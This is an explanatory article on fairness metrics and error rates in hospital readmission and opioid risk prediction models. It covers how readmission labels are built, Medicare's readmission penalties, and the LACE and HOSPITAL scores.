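# Fairness and accuracy of 30-day hospital readmission and opioid use disorder prediction models built from health records

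## What the two kinds of model do and how their errors are compared between groups

A hospital readmission model estimates how likely a patient is to return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. An opioid risk model estimates how likely a patient is to have opioid use disorder or to be harmed by opioids later. Opioid use disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis of problematic opioid use that causes impairment or distress. Most models of both kinds use data from electronic health records, including diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results, visits and clinical notes. Some use insurance claims or state prescription databases instead. The model gives each patient a score, and the software flags patients as high risk if their score is above a threshold chosen by the hospital or vendor.

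All of these models make mistakes, and researchers have asked whether the mistakes fall evenly on Black and white patients, women and men, old and young, and rich and poor. They have often disagreed about what "evenly" should mean. Part of the disagreement comes from arithmetic, and the rest depends on what happens to patients after a model flags them.

### Who uses the scores and what a flag sets off

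American hospitals try to limit readmissions partly because Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, penalizes those that have too many. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina has almost 1,200 beds and more than 100 discharges a day, so it cannot give every patient its full set of discharge services. In November 2017 it switched on a readmission score from Epic, its record system supplier, which appears in the chart as a number from 0 to 100 colored red, yellow or green. Case managers, therapists and physicians were meant to consult the score while arranging a discharge and give patients in red closer follow-up and extra services. Sperber, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*, ran workshops with those staff and found that use had faded. Many did not know the score existed, and some case managers had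 learned to look for the same warning signs themselves and no longer needed the red alert.

Other hospitals use the flag to decide who gets a specific service. *Mobile phone access and preferences among medical inpatients* (AboMoslim, Babili and colleagues, 2022) describes how care managers at Vancouver General Hospital grade each medical inpatient as low, moderate or high risk on a modified version of LACE, a points index based on the hospital stay, other illnesses and recent emergency visits. Moderate- and high-risk patients get a phone call within 48 hours of discharge. Low-risk patients get no call, even if they need one because of poverty or another problem the score leaves out. In a January 2020 survey of the wards, 58 of 81 respondents were graded moderate or high risk and so qualified for a call.

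Staffing can also affect the cutoff score for follow-up. According to *Association between post-hospital clinic and telephone follow-up provider visits with 30-day readmission*, 15 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Southern California aimed, between 2017 and 2019, to book a visit within seven days for medical patients with a LACE score of 11 or more. The health system encouraged hospitals with more resources to do the same for scores of 7 to 10.

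Opioid flags lead to a wider range of actions than readmission flags. From March to October 2023, the University of Wisconsin's hospital ran a program that read clinical notes as staff entered them and updated the probability of opioid misuse (taking opioids without a prescription or other than as prescribed). If the probability exceeded 0.05, an alert recommending a consult with the hospital's addiction specialists appeared whenever a provider opened the chart. *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that the program flagged 157 hospitalizations and that providers ordered a consult through the alert in 34 of them. Providers dismissed about nine in ten alerts without recording a reason.

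NarxCare, a commercial product from Bamboo Health, uses state databases of dispensed controlled drugs and does not need the health record. Prescribers and pharmacists see its scores when deciding whether to write or fill a prescription. One score, the Overdose Risk Score, runs from 0 to 999. KFF Health News' 2023 report *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes the case of Elizabeth Amirault, who was in severe pain before a hip replacement when a nurse practitioner in Indiana told her that her score was too high for him to give her any narcotics.

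The US Veterans Health Administration built its own tool, the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM), which estimates the risk of an overdose or a suicide-related event. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares STORM with Bamboo Health's NarxCare. A top-tier STORM score is supposed to lead to a case review, and the STORM screen lists safety measures from clinical guidelines. Bamboo Health's marketing material presented the NarxCare score as a way of "raising awareness", but its user guides recommended particular actions for particular score ranges. A pharmacist who sees a high score may decline to fill the prescription.

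### A future event and a present condition

Readmission models predict a future event that nobody can be sure of at discharge, so if a patient with a 30% risk stays well, that does not make the score wrong. The Wisconsin program looks for current opioid misuse, which a specialist can ask the patient about at the bedside when the alert fires. The uncertainty there comes from gaps in the notes and from what patients don't disclose. STORM and the NarxCare Overdose Risk Score predict future events, although people often group them with screeners like Wisconsin's under "opioid risk".

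Helping flagged patients can distort a readmission model's error counts. Suppose a flagged patient gets a phone call that clears up a medication mix-up, and stays home as a result. The record then shows a false alarm, because the patient was flagged but not readmitted. The better the help works, the less accurate the model will look on data from the hospital that uses it. A screener for a present condition avoids this problem, since a consult does not change whether the patient was misusing opioids on admission. Developers train and score both kinds of model against a label, the recorded outcome, which may differ from what happened. This is the screener's main weakness, because the label misses opioid misuse that nobody wrote down.

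### The error measures, from one table

In an invented example, group A has 1,000 patients. A model gives 800 of them a 5% risk of readmission and the other 200 a 30% risk. The predictions are exactly right, so 40 of the 800 and 60 of the 200 are readmitted. The hospital sets its threshold at 20%, so it flags the 200 patients with a 30% risk.

| Group A | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
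| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose 100 patients in a group of 1,000 have the outcome, and a model flags 200 patients, 60 of whom have it. The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome (100 of 1,000, or 10%). The false negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model did not flag (40 of 100, or 40%). Many papers report its complement, sensitivity, which is 60% here. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flagged (140 of 900, or 15.6%), and its complement is specificity. Positive predictive value, which computer scientists call precision, is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome (60 of 200, or 30%).

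Two further measures do not depend on the threshold. The AUC, or C-statistic, is the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The toy model's AUC is 0.72, with many ties because it gives only two possible scores. Calibration is agreement between the predicted risk and the observed rate of the outcome among patients given that prediction. The toy model is perfectly calibrated by construction.

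Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. If group A's two error rates stay the same but its base rate falls from 10% to 1%, its positive predictive value falls from 30% to just under 4%. This is a persistent problem for opioid scores, because overdose is much rarer than readmission. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) rebuilt NarxCare's overdose score from its published documentation. They trained and tested the rebuilt models on California prescription records from 2010 to 2023 and on national insurance claims from 2006 to 2022. Positive predictive value ranged from 1% to 32%, compared with the 75% that Bamboo Health reports.

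The comparison is loose because Bamboo Health trained its model on overdose deaths, whereas the rebuilt models predicted the receipt of addiction medication or diagnosis codes for opioid harm. The real product may also use inputs that the documentation leaves out. Still, a precision of 0.75 is hard to reach because only about 1% of the California patients had the outcome. At that base rate, a model that catches 60% of the cases would have to flag no more than about 2 in every 1,000 patients without the outcome.

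### Why comparisons between groups conflict

Group B also has 1,000 patients, 500 at 5% risk and 500 at 30%. The same model again predicts each patient's risk correctly, and the threshold is unchanged. In this group, 25 low-risk patients and 150 high-risk patients are readmitted.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 17.5% |
| Patients flagged | 200 | 500 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 14.3% |
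| False positive rate | 15.6% | 42.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.72 |

An auditor might compute parity ratios, which divide one group's error rate by the other's. Many audits accept values from 0.80 to 1.25. Group A's false negative rate is 2.8 times group B's, and group B's false positive rate is 2.7 times group A's, so the model fails badly on both. It would pass an audit of positive predictive values, where the ratio is exactly 1. Comparing AUCs would not have revealed the problem either. Despite the unequal error rates, the model treats a patient at 30% risk the same way in either group.

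The auditors apply different criteria. "Error rate balance", also called "equalized odds", requires both the false negative rate and the false positive rate to match across groups. "Equal opportunity" requires only the false negative rates to match. "Predictive parity" requires equal positive predictive value. Calibration within groups means that a given score corresponds to the same observed rate in each group, so 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome, whichever group they belong to.

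The conflict became famous through criminal justice. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's chance of reoffending, had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, and a lower false negative rate. The vendor answered that the score had equal predictive value for both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, went back to the same Florida data, on defendants scored in 2013 and 2014, and showed that the two findings belong together. Write p for a group's base rate, and FPR, FNR and PPV for the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value. Then in any group

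FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If a model has the same positive predictive value (PPV) in two groups but the groups' base rates (p) differ, its false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) cannot both be the same in the two groups. This follows from the formula FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR). In group A, the FPR is 0.111 × 2.333 × 0.6, or 15.6%. In group B, it is 0.212 × 2.333 × 0.857, or 42.4%. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so wherever the score had equal PPV for both groups, at least one of the two error rates had to differ.

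Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, with no threshold involved. They set three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups among people who do not. The scores in the example fail the second and third conditions. Patients who were readmitted had an average score of 20% in group A and 26.4% in group B, and those who were not had averages of 8.9% and 15.6%. The theorem shows that if two groups have the outcome at different rates and prediction is imperfect, no way of assigning scores can meet all three conditions. Scores can come close to meeting all three only if the rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. The same limit applies to a nurse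 estimating risks by eye.

The two groups' positive predictive values match in this example only because every flagged patient has the same score. If flagged patients' scores ranged from 20% to 90%, one group's might cluster near the bottom of that range and the other's near the top. A perfectly calibrated model would then have unequal positive predictive values as well.

*Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that groups with different base rates can have equal false negative rates and equal predictive value if their false positive rates are allowed to differ. The hospital could do this by leaving 150 of group B's 500 high-risk patients, picked at random, unflagged. Both groups would then have a false negative rate of 40% and a positive predictive value of 30%, with false positive rates of 15.6% in group A and 29.7% in group B. But 45 of those 150 patients would be readmitted, and all 150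 would miss a phone call that group A patients with the same risk receive. If the hospital instead lowered group A's false negative rate to 14.3%, it would have to flag about 514 more group A patients whose risk is only 5%, which would reduce group A's positive predictive value to 12%.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue against equal error rates as a target. They recommend that an institution estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can and then, in most settings, apply the same threshold to everyone. If the distribution of risk differs between groups, their error rates will differ under this policy, and forcing the rates to match means treating some people as riskier or safer than they are.

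The argument is persuasive as long as the scores are about equally informative for both groups, and calibration cannot establish that. Suppose group A's members get much of their care elsewhere, so their records are incomplete, and the 800 patients scored at 5% are really 100 with a 30% risk and 700 with a risk of about 1.4%. The 5% score is still perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 800 are readmitted. With fuller records the hospital would flag the extra 100, and group A's false negative rate would fall from 40% to 10%. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the similar example of a bank that rates loan applicants by neighborhood alone and denies loans to creditworthy people even though its scores are calibrated. A gap in error rates can therefore come from a real difference in how risk is spread or from a model that has less information about one group, and the two-by-two table looks the same in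 both cases.

### When a flag brings help and when it brings suspicion

In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) wrote their checklist with readmission models in mind. They deliberately did not specify which kind of difference between groups counts as bias, because the kind that matters depends on the setting, as the example of the invented patients shows.

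If flagged patients get a follow-up call, the patients who lose out are those who return within 30 days without having been called. The false negative rate is their share of all returning patients, and it is higher in group A, where the model missed 40 of 100, than in group B, where it missed 25 of 175. A false positive means an unneeded call and some wasted staff time. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* about models trained on a national register of addiction treatment discharges from 2015 to 2019. They write that, for a tool meant to direct support, unequal false negative rates mean missed chances to step in early and unequal false positive rates mean unnecessary monitoring.

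If the flag instead marked patients as overdose risks on a pharmacist's screen, and the numbers stayed the same, the patients harmed would be those who would never have overdosed but go home without their painkillers. This would happen to 350 of 825 such patients in group B and 140 of 900 in group A, so group B would be harmed more, with the same model and threshold.

KFF Health News cites a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warning that practices have dismissed patients over prescription-monitoring data, and also cites research linking rapid dose changes to withdrawal, depression and suicide. It is unknown which groups receive more of NarxCare's false positives. In 2023, McElfresh and colleagues found no public analysis of its scores by subgroup. In 2026, Wang, Stofer and colleagues wrote that outsiders still could not assess its fairness because key elements of the model are proprietary.

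Few flags are purely punitive or purely assistive. A falsely low overdose score can lead to a death, as McElfresh and colleagues note, so false negatives matter even when a tool is punitive. A flag meant to help can also cast suspicion on a patient. Frimpong and Hlormenu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, point out that patients underreport drug use because they fear judgment, legal trouble, or losing a job or custody of a child. At Wisconsin, the alert appeared to any inpatient provider who opened the chart, so a wrongly flagged patient was offered a consult, but the whole care team could also see a warning about opioid misuse. It therefore seems right to watch both error rates closely for opioid screeners, even when the official consequence is a benefit. For readmission scores, the false negative rate can reasonably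 take priority.

Equal false negative rates matter little if the follow-up service doesn't work, because the patients a model misses then lose nothing by going without it. The trial described in CTU Bern's *TARGET-READ* (2023) randomly assigned 1,386 patients at high risk of readmission in three Swiss centers to extra support around discharge or to a control group. Within 30 days, 21% of the supported patients had died or had an unplanned readmission, compared with 19% of the controls. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* that ranking patients by risk does not identify those who will benefit from a given intervention.

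The Wisconsin figures are more encouraging but come from a weaker design. UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* reports that about 8% of patients who had an addiction consult while the screener was running were readmitted within 30 days, down from 14% in the same months of the two previous years. This is a before-and-after comparison of a secondary outcome, and Frimpong and Hlormenu rightly treat it as an association. Afshar and colleagues found no change in readmissions across all adult inpatients.

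## How hospital records are turned into a 30-day readmission label

Hospital records list each stay with its admission date, discharge date and billing codes. To train or test a readmission model, analysts label each discharge 1 if the patient was readmitted within 30 days and 0 if not. They have to decide which discharges start the 30-day period, which returns count as readmissions and which hospitals' records to search. Teams that make different choices will get different readmission rates from the same patients and different error rates for the same model.

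### From a list of stays to a yes or no

The index admission is the hospital stay that starts the 30-day count. The *Readmissions Technical Appendix* from CHIA, the Massachusetts health data agency, defines the readmission rate as the number of readmissions divided by the number of index discharges that could have led to one.

Analysts disagree about whether a readmission can also count as an index admission, the stay that starts a 30-day window. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) audited LACE and two other models on state discharge databases from Maryland and Florida for 2016 to 2019. It counted any inpatient admission as an index admission, so a patient who is hospitalized repeatedly appears many times. *Early Prediction of Unplanned 30-Day Hospital Readmission* (2021) used 2016 health records from the vendor Cerner and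 kept one record per patient, so patients who return often count no more than others.

The next step is to drop discharges that cannot fairly lead to a readmission. This removes patients who died during the stay and patients transferred to another hospital, whose second stay begins at once and would otherwise be counted as a readmission. Medicare also drops patients who left against medical advice, because the hospital could not finish their care or plan their discharge. This exclusion is reasonable for judging hospitals, but a prediction model that follows it is not trained or tested on these patients, some of whom may need a follow-up call more than most.

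Analysts then look for another admission within 30 days of discharge. According to *All-Cause 30-Day Readmissions Methodology for All Inpatients*, a manual from the data vendor Premier, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, counts a same-day return to the same hospital only if it is for a different condition. The Cerner study started its window at day 1, so it did not count same-day returns.

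The last step separates planned returns from unplanned ones, since a hospital has no reason to prevent a scheduled operation. CMS does this with an algorithm that uses the billing codes of the return stay. It treats a few kinds of care, such as organ transplants, maintenance chemotherapy and rehabilitation, as always planned. Any other return counts as planned only if the patient had a procedure that doctors usually schedule and the main diagnosis was not an acute illness or a complication of care. So a patient who comes back on day 12 for chemotherapy gets a 0, the same label as a patient who stayed well at home, while one who comes back that day with pneumonia gets a 1.

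Many labels do not follow the CMS rules. Wang, Landers and colleagues found in 2022 that "unplanned" had no standard definition. Some researchers interviewed patients, some used other algorithms, and some hospitals counted any return that came through the emergency department. No one had tested how these substitutes affect different groups of patients. Black and poorer patients more often use emergency departments for routine care, so counting every return through the emergency department could label more of their returns as unplanned readmissions. *Predicting 30-day readmission using DRG-based hospitalization data* (2026) did not separate planned from unplanned returns, because the hospital's database had no reliable marker for planned stays. Its 13.0% readmission rate (8,104 of 62,106 discharges) includes scheduled returns, which raises it, and leaves out returns to other hospitals, which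 lowers it. Nobody can tell from the database which error is larger.

### The Medicare penalty

Hospitals care most about the version of the label that affects their Medicare payments. The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which Congress created in the Affordable Care Act, has cut these payments to hospitals with excess readmissions since October 2012. According to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, the program counts unplanned readmissions within 30 days, for any diagnosis, to the same hospital or another acute care hospital. It covers only patients whose first stay was for one of six reasons: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, or planned hip or knee replacement. Maryland's hospitals are exempt under a separate agreement.

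For each condition, CMS calculates an excess readmission ratio. It divides the number of readmissions predicted from the hospital's own performance by the number expected if an average hospital had treated the same patients, given their age and illnesses. A hospital with 110 predicted and 100 expected readmissions has a ratio of 1.10. CMS compares the ratio with the median among similar hospitals, and a hospital above the median loses up to 3% of its base payments for all its fee-for-service Medicare patients that year, including those with other conditions.

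Since fiscal year 2019, CMS has taken poverty into account by comparing each hospital with others that have a similar share of patients on both Medicare and full Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. IHA's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary*, from the Illinois hospital association, describes five groups of hospitals. The grouping seems to have spread the penalties fairly evenly. Becker's Hospital Review reports an average fiscal 2026 penalty of 0.33% at hospitals with the most patients on both programs and 0.35% at hospitals with the fewest.

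In October 2026, CMS began basing readmission penalties on two years of discharges instead of three. The fiscal 2027 penalties cover discharges from July 2023 to June 2025 and are the first to include patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of Medicare beneficiaries. *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that CMS is penalizing 2,334 hospitals (80%), up from 2,304 (78%) the year before. The typical cut is far below the cap. *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (HFMA, 2026), written by a hospital finance association before the final figures came out, estimated total penalties at 0.48% of payments to the penalized hospitals.

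In its *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), CMS says it will next add sepsis to its readmission penalties, starting in fiscal 2030, after sending hospitals confidential results for fiscal 2028 and 2029. The sepsis measure has more exclusions than most prediction models. Besides deaths, transfers and departures against advice, CMS excludes patients discharged to hospice, patients without 12 months of prior Medicare enrollment, and any sepsis stay within 30 days of an earlier eligible one, which it counts as a readmission, not a new index admission.

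Hospital readmission models tend to predict a different outcome from the one Medicare penalizes. The penalty covers Medicare patients with six conditions and counts readmissions to any hospital. The usual model covers all adult inpatients, and its label often counts only readmissions to the same hospital.

### Returns that the label misses

Between about 19% and 37% of readmissions are to a different hospital, depending on the patients. *Is same-hospital readmission rate a good surrogate for all-hospital readmission rate?* looked at 501,234 heart failure hospitalizations and found that 19.1% of readmissions were to a different hospital. *Are Your Patients Being Readmitted Elsewhere?* put the share at 23.3% in a national database of 1.56 million readmissions for all causes. The share was higher in a study of patients recovering from operations such as heart bypass and hip fracture repair,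 reported by Medical Xpress (2013), in which 54,264 of 86,200 readmitted patients, or 63%, went back to the hospital that had operated. When the researchers ranked hospitals by all readmissions instead of same-hospital readmissions, 42% of hospitals moved to a different fifth of the ranking.

Records from a whole health system can still miss many readmissions. The Cleveland Clinic, which owns many of the hospitals in its area, tracks readmissions through a billing system that covers its main campus and its regional hospitals in northeast Ohio. *Impact of an electronic medical record-based appointment order on outpatient cardiology follow-up*, a study of 39,209 cardiovascular discharges from 2012 to 2017, cites an internal audit which found that this system captures 78.3% of all readmissions, so it misses about one in five.

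State discharge databases link a patient's stays across hospitals, so they can capture readmissions to a different hospital, but only within the same state. If a patient is discharged from a Maryland hospital and readmitted in Washington, DC, Maryland's database doesn't show the readmission. *Introduction to the HCUP Nationwide Readmissions Database (NRD), 2019*, from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), has an appendix on the effect of patient numbers that work only within one state.

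For a fairness audit, it matters more whether the records miss the same share of returns in every group, and that share differs by insurance. In the national database, patients on Medicare or Medicaid were more likely to return to a different hospital, as were rural patients and those who had long stays, went on to a nursing facility, or had earlier treatment for alcohol or drug use. Younger patients and those who had been severely ill in the first stay more often returned to the same hospital.

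A related problem in private Medicare plans is that the first stay can be missing from the data. *Assessment of Completeness of Hospital Readmission Rates Reported in Medicare Advantage Contracts* compared the quality data that 441 plan contracts submitted for 2015 with the plans' own records of care. Of 1,175,341 index admissions, 14% were absent from the quality data. Patients were readmitted within 30 days after 23.6% of the absent stays, about twice the 11.7% rate that the plans reported. For its new sepsis measure, CMS will use hospital claims and the plans' encounter records instead of relying on what the plans choose to report.

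There is less evidence on race, and it has the same limitation. *Racial Disparities in 7-Day Readmissions from an Adult Hospital Medicine Service* measured differences between racial groups at a single San Francisco center but had no data on returns to other hospitals, several of which are within a few miles. The true gap between Black and white patients is larger than the measured one if Black patients there are more likely to go to another hospital, and smaller if they are less likely.

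Some patients return to the hospital within 30 days but are still labeled 0 (not readmitted). An observation stay can keep a patient in a hospital bed overnight, but the hospital bills it as outpatient care, so it does not count as an admission. In one year of Medicare claims, Sheehy and colleagues found that nearly one in five rehospitalizations went unrecognized because either the first stay or the return was an observation stay, according to an editorial in The Hospitalist. Because hospitals choose which kind of stay to bill, a change in billing habits can lower the readmission rate even if just as many patients return. Emergency visits that end with the patient going home do not count either. *Inpatient Readmissions and Emergency Department Visits within 30 Days* (2015) reports that at two facilities, about one in five patients came to the emergency department within 30 days of discharge,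 and over half of these were readmitted. The rest, somewhat under one in ten discharged patients, returned for care but would be labeled 0.

CMS counts these returns in its "excess days in acute care" measures, which add up days in the emergency department, under observation and in readmission. The measures cover heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and one for diabetes is to follow. They are part of a program that pays hospitals for reporting data, and they do not affect the readmission penalty.

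A patient who goes home and dies on day 5 without returning has no readmission, so the label is 0 under the definition in the Maryland and Florida audit. A high score for that patient counts as a false positive in the audit. The Swiss TARGET-READ trial avoided this by counting either death or unplanned readmission as the outcome, which few prediction models do.

### What missing returns do to the error rates

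Suppose two groups, C and D, each have 1,000 discharges and 100 true readmissions. In both groups, a model flags 60 of the 100 patients who are readmitted and 180 of the 900 who are not. The hospital's records include 90 of group C's readmissions and 70 of group D's, missing the rest at random. In group D, the records then include 42 of the 60 flagged readmissions and 28 of the 40 unflagged ones.

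| | Truth, both groups | Measured, group C | Measured, group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmissions counted | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Of these, flagged | 60 | 54 | 42 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20.4% | 21.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 22.5% | 17.5% |

The missing returns do not change the false negative rate, because the records omit the same proportion of returns among flagged and unflagged patients. Positive predictive value falls, because the number of flagged patients stays at 240 while fewer of their returns are recorded. Its parity ratio is 17.5/22.5, or 0.78, so a fair model fails an audit that requires at least 0.80. The model will also seem miscalibrated. If it correctly gives the flagged patients an average risk of 25%, it will seem to overestimate risk in group D, where the records show 17.5%. A developer who lowered group D's scores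 to fit the records would start to miss patients whose real risk had not changed.

Group D's 70% capture is within the range that the studies of same-hospital returns found. Group C's 90% is generous.

The measured false negative rate stays accurate if returns are lost at random, but the national database suggests that they are not. In group D, which has 30 missing returns, the true rate is 40%. If 25 of the missing returns belong to flagged patients and 5 to unflagged ones, the records hold 35 returns from each, and the measured rate is 50%. If 5 belong to flagged patients and 25 to unflagged ones, the measured rate is 15 of 70, or 21%. Long stays raise a patient's LACE score and also make a return elsewhere more likely, which makes the first case more likely. Severe illness brings patients back to the same hospital, which makes the second more likely. An auditor with one hospital's records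 cannot tell which effect is larger without linked data from other hospitals or from insurers.

### Use of care and need for care

Even a complete count of returns would measure hospital use, and some object that use is a poor stand-in for need. The best-known example comes from a different kind of model. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that health systems used to pick patients for extra help with complex illnesses, using records and claims from one large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. The score predicted future health costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so a model that accurately predicted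 cost ranked them as needing less. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cutoff for automatic enrollment, and would have made up 46.5% if the cutoff had reflected illness. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mix of cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

Wang, Landers and colleagues point out that whether a patient is readmitted depends not only on how ill they are but also on their insurance, how easily they can reach a hospital, their willingness to seek care and what local hospitals can offer. A patient who should return but cannot afford to is labeled 0, and a model trained on many such patients will predict low risk for people like them. They found this concern with all four of the widely used models they examined, including LACE and HOSPITAL.

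Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, but they had more recorded readmissions in the Maryland data of Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 12.8% against 11.1%. Hospital use can overstate medical need as well as understate it, if people return for problems that a family doctor would have handled. Differences by insurance are just as hard to interpret. In 2020, AHRQ counted 13.6 readmissions per 100 index admissions among Medicaid patients and 11.9 among patients who paid for themselves or were not charged. The uninsured may have been healthier, or they may have avoided returning because of the bill. Wang, Weiner and colleagues therefore warn that a gap in error rates may reflect how groups use care and where care is lacking.

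Hospitals can reasonably reply that cost in the 2019 study was a stand-in for something else the health systems wanted to know, whereas readmission is often the outcome a hospital wants to prevent. It disrupts patients' lives, takes up beds and brings a penalty. On this view, a low score is correct for a patient who will not come back in any event, because the discharge team has no readmission to prevent.

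A readmission label suits a hospital that uses its score to cut readmissions, provided the label counts returns to other hospitals, as the readmission penalty does. It does not suit a score that decides who gets help in general. At Vancouver General, the patient who is too poor or too wary to come back may need the follow-up call most. Adding emergency visits and observation stays to the label would catch more people in trouble, but only those who reached a hospital. Adding deaths would also catch some who never did.

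## LACE, HOSPITAL and the Medicare model audited in Maryland and Florida

Some readmission models are simple enough for outsiders to check. LACE and HOSPITAL are point scores that a nurse can add up at the bedside, and Medicare publishes the equations it uses to compare hospitals. A Johns Hopkins University team reviewed LACE and HOSPITAL on paper in 2022. In 2024 it ran all three models on 10.6 million hospital stays in Maryland and Florida and compared their errors by race and income.

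### What goes into the three models

LACE is named after its four items: length of stay, acuity of the admission, comorbidity (other illnesses) and emergency visits. Van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues built it in *Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death* (2010) by following 4,812 medical and surgical patients who left 11 Ontario hospitals between October 2002 and July 2006. Within a month of discharge, 385 of them (8.0%) had died or had an unplanned readmission. The team tested 48 characteristics and kept the four that independently predicted this outcome, dropping age, sex, living alone and having a regular doctor. On a million Ontario discharges from 2004 to 2008, LACE had an AUC of 0.684.

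Developers built the seven-item HOSPITAL score from medical discharges at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston between July 2009 and June 2010, according to I.M. Matters' *Score can predict readmission risk* (2013). The score predicts only "potentially avoidable" readmissions, a narrower outcome than the one LACE predicts. To identify these, an algorithm called SQLape excludes foreseeable returns, such as those for chemotherapy, and returns for a problem in an organ system that was not affected during the first stay. In *International Validity of the "HOSPITAL" Score to Predict 30-day Potentially Avoidable Readmissions*, Donzé, Williams and colleagues (2016) tested the score on 117,065 medical discharges in 2011 from nine hospitals in the United States, Canada, Israel and Switzerland. The AUC was 0.72, and 22.8% of the patients in the high-risk band had a potentially avoidable readmission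 to the same hospital.

| Score | Item | Points |
|---|---|---|
| LACE (0 to 19) | Length of stay | 0 for under a day; 1, 2 or 3 for that many days; 4 for 4–6 days; 5 for 7–13; 7 for 14 or more |
| | Emergency admission | 3 |
| | Other illnesses (Charlson index) | Index value up to 3; 5 if it is 4 or more |
| | Emergency visits in the past six months | 1 each, up to 4 |
| HOSPITAL (0 to 13) | Hemoglobin below 12 g/dL at discharge | 1 |
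| | Discharge from an oncology service | 2 |
| | Sodium below 135 mmol/L at discharge | 1 |
| | Any coded procedure during the stay | 1 |
| | Urgent or emergency admission | 1 |
| | Admissions in the past year | 2 for 2–5; 5 for more than 5 |
| | Stay of five days or more | 2 |

A patient who is admitted through the emergency department (3 points), stays five days (4), has heart failure (2), and had one emergency visit in the previous six months (1) scores 10 on LACE, the usual threshold for high risk. In the Ontario data, a score of 10 corresponded to a 12.2% chance of death or unplanned readmission. If the same patient also had a scan and a low hemoglobin, they would score 5 on HOSPITAL, which is intermediate risk because the high-risk band starts at 7. Donzé and colleagues counted a missing blood test as normal, so an untested patient can score lower than an equally ill patient who was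 tested.

The Medicare model is the hospital-wide readmission measure, which is separate from the measures for the six conditions in the penalty program. It combines five models, covering surgery and gynecology, general medicine, cardiorespiratory, cardiovascular and neurology, into one risk-adjusted rate per hospital, according to the National Quality Forum's *1789 Measure Worksheet*. Each is a logistic regression on age, main diagnosis, other illnesses and a hospital effect, according to *Community factors and hospital wide readmission rates*. The Johns Hopkins team removed the hospital effect and used the rest to estimate each patient's risk. The team applied the measure to adults of all ages, although CMS had designed it for Medicare patients aged 65 and over.

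That claims-only version of the measure is now out of date. *Hospital-Level Nurse Communication and 30-Day Readmission in United States Acute Care Hospitals* (2026) describes its replacement, a hybrid measure that combines claims with clinical data from electronic health records. Hospitals had to submit the clinical data for discharges from July 2025 to June 2026 by October 1, 2026, according to the eCQI Resource Center's *CMS' Hospital Quality Reporting system is now open for submission*.

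### The 2022 review on paper

Wang, Landers and colleagues wrote their 2022 checklist for hospitals choosing a readmission model. The hospital first defines what the model predicts and how staff will use it, then gathers the published evidence, and then answers 11 questions covering six sources of bias in four stages.

| Stage | Sources of bias | What the questions ask |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and design | Label, modeling | Does the predicted outcome stand in well for patients' needs? Do the inputs, or missing inputs, put a group at a disadvantage? |
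| Data collection | Population, measurement | Do the training patients resemble those the hospital will score? Is the same information equally complete for everyone? |
| Validation | Missing validation | Did anyone compare the model's performance between groups? |
| Use | Human use | Could staff respond differently to the same score in different patients? |

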